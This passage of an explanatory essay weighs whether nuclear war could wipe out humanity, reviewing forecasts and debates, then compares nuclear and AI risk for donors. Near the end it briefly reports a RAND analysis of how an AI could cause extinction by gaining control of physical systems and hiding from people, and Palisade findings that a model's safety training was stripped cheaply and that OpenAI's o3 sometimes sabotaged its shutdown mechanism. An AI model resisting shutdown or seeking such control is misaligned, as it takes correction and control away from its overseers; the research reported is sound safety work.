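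Every refuge has weaknesses. New Zealand has little industry and would run short of imported fuel and medicine. Australia is an American ally, which makes an attack on it more likely. Jehn and colleagues also report that fish catches would fall in most seas, which would hurt the fishing communities Oman cites. But they asked where a society could keep functioning, which is a much higher standard than somebody surviving. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu lack the manufacturing to sustain an industrial society without trade, but Jehn and colleagues suggest they could maintain traditional ways of life because they produce plenty of food. Each has hundreds of thousands of people, many times more than Oman's minimum.

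### How few people would be too few?

Rodriguez instead assumed that a catastrophe had already killed 50%, 90% or 99.99% of humanity, and judged how likely extinction would then be. The 50% case leaves buildings and climate intact. The 90% case includes a nuclear winter and wrecked infrastructure, and the 99.99% case adds biological weapons. The table shows her judgements and the number of survivors from a population of 8 billion.

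| Share killed | Survivors | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Extinction "exceedingly unlikely" (Rodriguez) |
| 90% | 800 million | "Very unlikely" (Rodriguez) |
| 99% | 80 million | |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | "Fairly unlikely" (Rodriguez) |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | Still below 50% (Rodriguez) |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | Above 50% (Rodriguez) |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 | Top of Oman's range for the minimum |

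Rodriguez expects many more deaths after the initial catastrophe in the 90% case, perhaps until only hundreds of thousands of people remain. But the survivors would still have food, tools, fuel and books, and she estimates that these supplies would last between about a year and a decade or more, long enough for some people to learn to farm and fish. They would also live far apart, so a drought or an epidemic that wiped out one group would not affect others.

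Rodriguez illustrates this with a calculation. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that they all die out is *p* to the power *n*. If 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 0.03%. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, but she finds it implausible that a group that large would have a 99% chance of dying out.

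The weak point is the assumption that the groups' chances of survival are independent. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect every group at once. If there were a 2% chance that the cold was too severe for anyone to find food anywhere, the risk of extinction would be at least 2%, however many groups there were. Having many groups protects humanity against local bad luck, but protection against a shared disaster comes from conditions differing from place to place. The models show a much milder winter in the south. Neglected nuclear reactors might melt down, but most are far from the likely refuges, and Australia has only one. Rodriguez spent just two to three hours on whether people could farm through a nuclear winter, and she called her work a first step.

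### Would survivors know how to live?

One reader of Ladish's essay on the EA Forum worried that refugees could overwhelm places like New Zealand. They might eat the seed grain and breeding animals that a recovery would need. Rodriguez expects fighting over food to die down once there are few enough people for the food available, but that assumes the survivors haven't destroyed the means of producing more. Distance is a better defence, because reaching New Zealand takes a long journey in a working ship or aircraft, and islands can close their borders more easily than other countries. Refugees could make the famine in some refuges much worse, but to cause extinction they would have to ruin all of them, including small islands that few could reach.

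The same reader doubted that people who had lost agriculture could go back to hunting and gathering. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for thousands of years. Rodriguez replies that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers who already know how to feed themselves. She also checked a popular survival handbook and found that it covered nearly all the skills Henrich's explorers had lacked.

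But her reply was about a disaster that leaves the climate alone. People develop local knowledge over generations, and a nuclear winter would change the local climate within months, then change it again as the soot cleared. A farmer who knows when to plant maize may not know what to plant when the summer is 5 °C colder. This is a good reason to expect more deaths than you would estimate from the number of subsistence farmers, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because some places would stay warm enough for familiar crops, and people elsewhere already grow crops that tolerate cold.

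### One in 170 billion?

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the EA Forum, argued in 2024 that the risk was far lower than even Oman thought. He put the chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² (about 1 in 170 billion) a year between 2025 and 2050. This figure includes the chance that the war happens, which Ladish's does not.

Grilo made two estimates and combined them. He based one on combatant deaths in past wars, using 111 statistical models, and got 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. For the other, he multiplied three probabilities:

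0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The 1.31% is the yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, which Grilo derived from a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. The 4.22% is the chance that such a war leaves the world with too little food. He calculated it by simulating a million wars that varied in the number of explosions, the share aimed at cities and the amount of soot, and he counted food as insufficient when the soot exceeded about 84 Tg. The one in a million is the chance that such a famine kills everyone, which he chose because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

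A reader objected that this last number did not follow. The lifespan of a typical species gives its average risk of extinction over all years, while Grilo needed the risk during a worldwide famine. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that only a famine on this scale would put them in the position of a typical species. That answer is an intuition. The units are also a problem, because one in a million is a risk per year and the famine could last several years.

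Another reader thought any number this small was overconfident, because believing it would mean you could make 170 billion independent predictions and expect only one to be wrong. The reader gave the example of a program that should print random digits but prints 200 zeros in a row. The odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 10²⁰⁰, so a bug is a far better explanation. Similarly, the reader argued, almost all the extinction risk would come from something Grilo's model had missed. Even a 10% chance that the true risk is 0.001% a year would put the overall annual risk at one in a million or more.

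Grilo agreed that people should average over their uncertainty in this way. But he replied that a poorly understood risk is not necessarily a high one, and that his estimate of one in a million already allowed for unknown causes. He pointed out that a group of experienced forecasters had put the risk at about 3.6 in a million a year. For them to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk, which he thought would be very surprising.

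It would not be very surprising. If Grilo kept his figures for war and famine but assumed that 0.65% of such famines ended in extinction, his three-part calculation would match the forecasters' number. Nothing in his data rules out that percentage. He also gets a lower result because he combines the two estimates using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If both estimates are equally likely to be right, the probability to act on is their ordinary average, which is 47 times higher.

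The critics' argument also applies to Ladish, but much less strongly, because 1% is a far more modest claim. Even if a severe nuclear winter were certain, the southern refuges, the remaining food and the tiny number of people needed for recovery make it reasonable to be 99% confident that someone would survive, but 99.999% confidence is much harder to justify. Bucky noted that a low figure assumes people have thought of every important way a nuclear war could kill everyone. Ladish himself pointed out that scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s, almost four decades after Hiroshima.

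### Larger arsenals and other weapons

When a reader asked for a number, Shulman put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1%. He therefore judged efforts to prevent nuclear war mainly by the deaths and disruption they would avert. His warning about a new arms race concerned far larger arsenals, which he said could be many times larger still if AI and robotics greatly sped up economic growth.

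Oman had considered larger arsenals in 2012. He expected the harm to grow more slowly than the number of warheads, because there is a limited number of cities to burn. He thought the extent of the southern hemisphere's involvement in the war mattered most. Millions of warheads would be enough to attack the refuges as well as the main enemies.

A disease engineered as a weapon could also kill people in refuges that the bombs and the worst of the cold had spared, so the survival chances of widely separated groups would no longer be independent. Shulman noted that the Soviet Union had worked on pandemic weapons for use in an all-out war. A LessWrong reader countered that diseases would spread poorly once air travel and trade had stopped. Ladish expected nuclear weapons to have far greater effects than any other weapons, and doubted that states would hide those other weapons, since a secret weapon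 can't deter anyone. But the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret.

Ladish limited his claim to present arsenals, but he thought the size of the Cold War stockpiles was a decent reason to expect the world might one day have that many warheads again.

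## Does a low extinction risk put nuclear war below AI?

Ladish's essay convinced some readers that nuclear war deserves much less attention than AI. A LessWrong moderator added it to the forum's list of recommended posts, writing that even many people who work on existential risk wrongly thought a nuclear war could wipe out humanity. A reviewer in the 2020 Review used it to explain why longtermists focus so much on AI, saying that nuclear war "probably isn't an x-risk", though preventing one might still be quite important.

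A member of the team that runs LessWrong went further in a comment on *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, announcing a $100 donation to thank Ladish. The donor already thought AI was more important, but after reading the essay, they no longer counted nuclear risk among the top ten things they should be thinking about, and doubted that other people should either. They said this affected how they worked to build the field of existential risk.

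### What Max Daniel objected to

Max Daniel agreed that a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors, but objected that the essay covered only deaths within about 20 years. A war might permanently destroy industrial technology, which would rule out most of the best futures and leave people unable to deflect an asteroid. Daniel thought this unlikely, but he was far less sure of it than of some people surviving. He pointed out that everything in the essay could be true and nuclear war could still be a major indirect existential risk.

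Ladish agreed that nobody had a good idea of the total risk. He expected survivors to keep the most important survival skills and regain lost technology fairly quickly. He planned to write about how nuclear war, climate change and biological weapons might compound one another.

Daniel also thought it harmful to spread a claim that people could shorten to "nuclear war isn't that dangerous", because the belief that nuclear war would be extremely bad may be part of the reason there hasn't been one. He didn't expect one forum post to change any government's policy, but he was concerned about a growing body of such work. A LessWrong commenter argued more bluntly that people are better off overestimating the danger.

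Someone who had campaigned against nuclear weapons for 40 years took the opposite view. People call nuclear war "Armageddon" or "the apocalypse", and in those stories only God decides what happens. The campaigner argued that this exaggeration makes nuclear war seem horrible and beyond human control, which excuses people from doing anything about it. Ruhl (2023) offers some support for this in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors from the charity adviser Founders Pledge. Ruhl recalls Cold War jokes that mocked any attempt to limit the damage of a nuclear war as futile.

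The campaigner has the better argument. If governments dread losing all their major cities as much as anything, as Daniel suggested, they don't need to believe that nuclear war could cause extinction to be deterred. The taboo on chemical weapons doesn't depend on fear of extinction either. Nobody thinks those weapons could end the world, yet Ruhl reports that the taboo seems to have survived Syria's violations in the 2010s. But Daniel was right that the essay's title makes it easy to summarize it wrongly.

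### Putting the two risks together

The total existential risk from nuclear war is

P(war) × [P(extinction | war) + P(no extinction | war) × P(other permanent loss | war, no extinction)],

where the vertical bar means "given". Ladish put a ceiling on the first term in the brackets. The second covers every other way a war could ruin humanity's future, including an extinction that comes generations later.

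Some made-up numbers show how much the second term can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a full-scale war this century and a 0.01% chance that such a war kills everyone. Extinction then contributes 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.001%. If survivors face a 2% chance of some other permanent loss, that contributes about 0.2%, which is 200 times as much. With Ladish's ceiling of 1% for extinction, extinction alone could contribute up to 0.1%, so dismissing even direct extinction as negligible requires a much lower figure, such as Oman's.

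The chance of nuclear war is very uncertain. Ruhl cites an average of several forecasts, compiled by Luisa Rodriguez, that gives a 1.1% yearly chance of any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. If the 0.38% chance stayed constant, the chance of a US-Russia nuclear war by 2100 would be about 25%, though not every such war would be full-scale. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war at around 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%.

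The chance of a permanent loss is even harder to estimate. One of Ladish's readers cited two models from a 2022 study led by David Denkenberger, who researches ways to feed people after a global catastrophe. A full-scale nuclear war reduced the expected value of the long-term future by 24% in one model and 7% in the other. If the chance of war were 10%, the expected losses would be 2.4% and 0.7%. The reader thought both models were too pessimistic, but they show that estimates of the total expected loss can vary widely even when the risk of extinction is tiny.

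### Would civilization recover?

Optimists point out that survivors would inherit books, tools, and metal that earlier generations had already mined and refined. In a discussion of the post *If you leave 1,000 − 10,000 humans alive*, one participant argued that a single group of about 300 people would be enough to rebuild the species. Another thought the evidence was too weak to justify that much confidence, because species that lose nearly all their members are usually in danger.

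Rebuilding the population is also much easier than rebuilding industry. Some of Ladish's LessWrong readers feared that people without modern machinery couldn't reach enough of the remaining coal and oil to rebuild it. Ladish doubted that this would hold humanity back permanently, but said he would love to see an in-depth analysis.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, rejects the optimists' idea that a collapse would simply return people to an earlier stage of history, from which they could advance again. He makes this criticism in a 2023 chapter that Ruhl summarises. Past collapses set societies back only a little, and the early steps that led to today's society may no longer be possible. No global industrial society has ever collapsed, so there is no record of how often one recovers.

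He also argues that a recovered civilization might be worse than this one. If today's world is more peaceful and liberal than the average industrial civilization, a rebuilt one would probably be closer to average. Harsh conditions might also favour militarised dictatorships. This argument seems stronger than the one about fuel, because it applies even if survivors rebuild everything. But nobody knows whether today's institutions arose by luck, or whether a bad regime would last for centuries or forever.

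In the discussion of *How will a nuclear war end*, a reader who accepted Ladish's analysis pointed out that governments that survived the first exchange could keep fighting through a nuclear winter, making it harder to survive and rebuild.

### Who would control advanced AI?

Carl Shulman raised a more immediate danger in his reply to Grilo, who had estimated a very small yearly risk of extinction. If a war with Russia wrecked the NATO economies and their supply of computer chips while AI was advancing rapidly, China might dominate the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Shulman thought this would greatly affect the chance that one dictator's values became permanent. In his view, Grilo's focus on extinction left out most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons.

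Shulman's argument applies even without a severe nuclear winter or the collapse of civilization, because a war that left most of the world intact could still change who built the most powerful technology and under what pressures.

Grilo replied that the United States might attack China to avoid losing its position, and that there had been little research on whether AI developed in a dictatorship would lead to permanent tyranny. He wouldn't be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war causing permanent tyranny this century was below 1 in 100 million. That is far too confident, because if the chance of war is 10%, it implies that a war would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing permanent tyranny.

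His better objection is that people worried about permanent tyranny should look for the best ways to prevent it, and it would be a surprising coincidence if reducing nuclear risk were one of them. Grilo guessed that most of this danger doesn't involve a major catastrophe.

Shulman still gives AI much more weight. He wrote that he had favoured spending less than 1% as much on nuclear work unrelated to AI as on AI, because the risks from AI were larger, more likely in the near term, more neglected and easier to reduce. He also thought the chance of extinction was much closer to the total existential risk for AI than for nuclear weapons. Leaving out indirect effects therefore understates nuclear risk more than it understates AI risk.

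### How do published estimates compare?

The most influential estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with humanity's. His definition includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. One participant in the discussion of *Are we already past the precipice* complained that people had used these numbers as an excuse to dismiss nuclear war. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said the nuclear situation had worsened because of the war in Ukraine, a likely new arms race and a fall in funding.

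The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked narrower questions. Experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record at predicting events over shorter periods, estimated the chance that each danger would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, meaning that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The table gives the median answers, and the expert figures come from specialists in each danger.

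| Estimate | Outcome | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tournament experts | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 8% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 4% | 2.1% |

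AI is rated the greater risk in every row except the last, but by very different amounts. Ord considered it 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while both groups in the tournament thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. For catastrophes short of extinction, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first.

The tournament figures also suggest a higher risk than Ladish's 1% ceiling. Dividing the nuclear extinction estimate by the catastrophe estimate gives roughly 7% for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters. Medians from separate questions don't divide exactly, and the participants had to allow for larger arsenals later in the century, which Ladish excluded. Even so, people who had spent months on the question were less confident than he was that a terrible nuclear war would leave survivors.

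More recent forecasts don't settle the ranking. In a survey that the same institute published in 2024, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In 2025, the institute checked some of the tournament's early predictions. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the low estimates of AI risk less, although forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating the chance that it will kill people.

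Individual guesses about AI risk still vary widely. An EA Forum writer who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it nearly certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts as bgarfinkel, gives a reason to distrust any such ranking. He observes that people in this field worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. When people first hear of a strange new danger, it can be reasonable for them to give it a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If those first guesses are well calibrated, closer study should lower about nine in ten of them. People have studied nuclear explosions for 80 years, so part of the gap between 0.1% and 10% may reflect how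 much better they understand nuclear weapons than AI. That doesn't make 10% too high for AI, but the AI estimate should change more than the nuclear one as evidence comes in.

### Could AI use nuclear war to kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon applied something like Ladish's method to AI, examining whether it could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that even if an AI set off every warhead in the world, the blasts, fallout and cooling would probably leave survivors. They were more worried about disease, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. They thought extinction by any of these routes was possible but extremely difficult to bring about.

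To cause human extinction, an AI would need to make that its goal, gain control of important physical systems, win people's help or hide from them, and keep operating after they were gone. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

The RAND study supports Ladish on nuclear war, since the effect on survivors depends little on who fired the missiles. But it has the same limits as his essay. It would be an existential catastrophe if an AI took permanent control of the world without killing everyone, but a study of extinction doesn't count that outcome. An AI could also combine several methods and hunt down survivors, which a nuclear winter can't do.

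The two risks also overlap because AI could lead to nuclear war. In a discussion of the *Nuclear weapons problem profile* by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, one commenter tentatively guessed that AI might account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years. Another argued that many paths from AI to extinction run through pandemics, wars or failures of the food supply, and wanted people to hedge by working on those as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable about the connection. If rivalry over AI leads to a nuclear war, a ranking could count the same deaths under both risks.

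### Why the larger risk may not come first

A donor needs to know how much risk the next dollar would remove, which depends on how tractable and neglected a problem is as well as on its size. Suppose the existential risk is 10% from AI and 0.2% from nuclear war. If a grant could remove a thousandth of the nuclear risk but only a hundred-thousandth of the AI risk, the nuclear grant would do twice as much good, even though the AI risk is fifty times larger. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

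The evidence on tractability is discouraging for some kinds of nuclear work. *Intermediate goals for reducing risks from nuclear weapons* compared four types of goal and tentatively judged reducing the odds of nuclear conflict to be the least promising at the margin. Ruhl stresses that experts disagree even about basic policy questions, such as whether a promise never to strike first would help. A commenter on *Near term focus robustness and flow through effects* argued that preventing nuclear war is also worth less if advanced AI arrives soon and makes the world much safer, because nuclear war would then threaten humanity for fewer years.

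Nuclear work is more neglected than it used to be, which strengthens the case for it. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the field's largest funders, decided in 2021 to leave it, and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 removed another hoped-for source of money. Governments spend heavily on deterrence, but Ruhl argues that philanthropists neglect what to do after deterrence fails, such as how to stop a small nuclear war from growing into a large one.

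Donors in effective altruism have mostly chosen AI. By Grilo's count in 2024, grantmakers aligned with the movement had influenced $15.3 million of spending on nuclear risk. Kairos, which recruits and trains people for AI safety, has since announced a two-year grant of $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), more than three times Grilo's total. 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping the transition to AGI go well, though it still lists nuclear weapons as a pressing problem, below the risks from AI.

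In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an international halt to large AI training runs. He wrote that governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange if stopping the training runs required it.

His ranking follows if AI is nearly certain to kill everyone and a nuclear war is not. If a war has a 2% chance of causing permanent loss, as guessed earlier, a policy that raised the chance of war by 10 percentage points would need to cut the existential risk from AI by only about 0.2 points to offset the added risk. But this calculation ignores the billions of people a war could kill, and assumes the policy would work. A LessWrong commenter warned that countries would find it harder to cooperate after a nuclear war, and that a war fought over AI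 alignment would discredit the idea of alignment.

Ladish's career shifted toward AI, as his readers' attention did, though this doesn't prove that he considers nuclear war unimportant. He worked on security at the AI company Anthropic and then founded Palisade Research, which tests what AI systems can do and how people might lose control of them. In 2023, he and three colleagues showed that someone could remove the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200. In 2025, Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

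### The case for keeping nuclear work a high priority

A person can fully accept Ladish's claim and still give nuclear war a high priority because it could kill so many people alive today. If a war between the United States and Russia has a 0.38% chance of happening each year and would kill the more than 5 billion people that Xia and colleagues estimated, the average is 19 million deaths a year. Even if only one such war in ten were that deadly and the others killed nobody, the average would be 1.9 million, about three times the number of people malaria kills each year. Shulman judges nuclear projects by the present lives they could save, and compares them with the charities that save the most lives for their cost.

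For longtermists, the case rests on indirect risk. Ruhl argues that large wars are disproportionately worse than small ones, because severe cooling, collapse and a bad recovery all become more likely as the war grows. He therefore wants donors to focus on relations between the great powers and keeping any nuclear war small. He argues that early private work can steer much larger government budgets, and cites the American programme that helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War.

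That kind of work could also lower the risk from AI, since the United States and China would have to avoid war and keep talking to agree on limits for either technology. Shulman thinks opportunities to reduce the chance of nuclear war very cheaply are extremely rare, but that a donor who found one would save many lives now and could also greatly help future generations.
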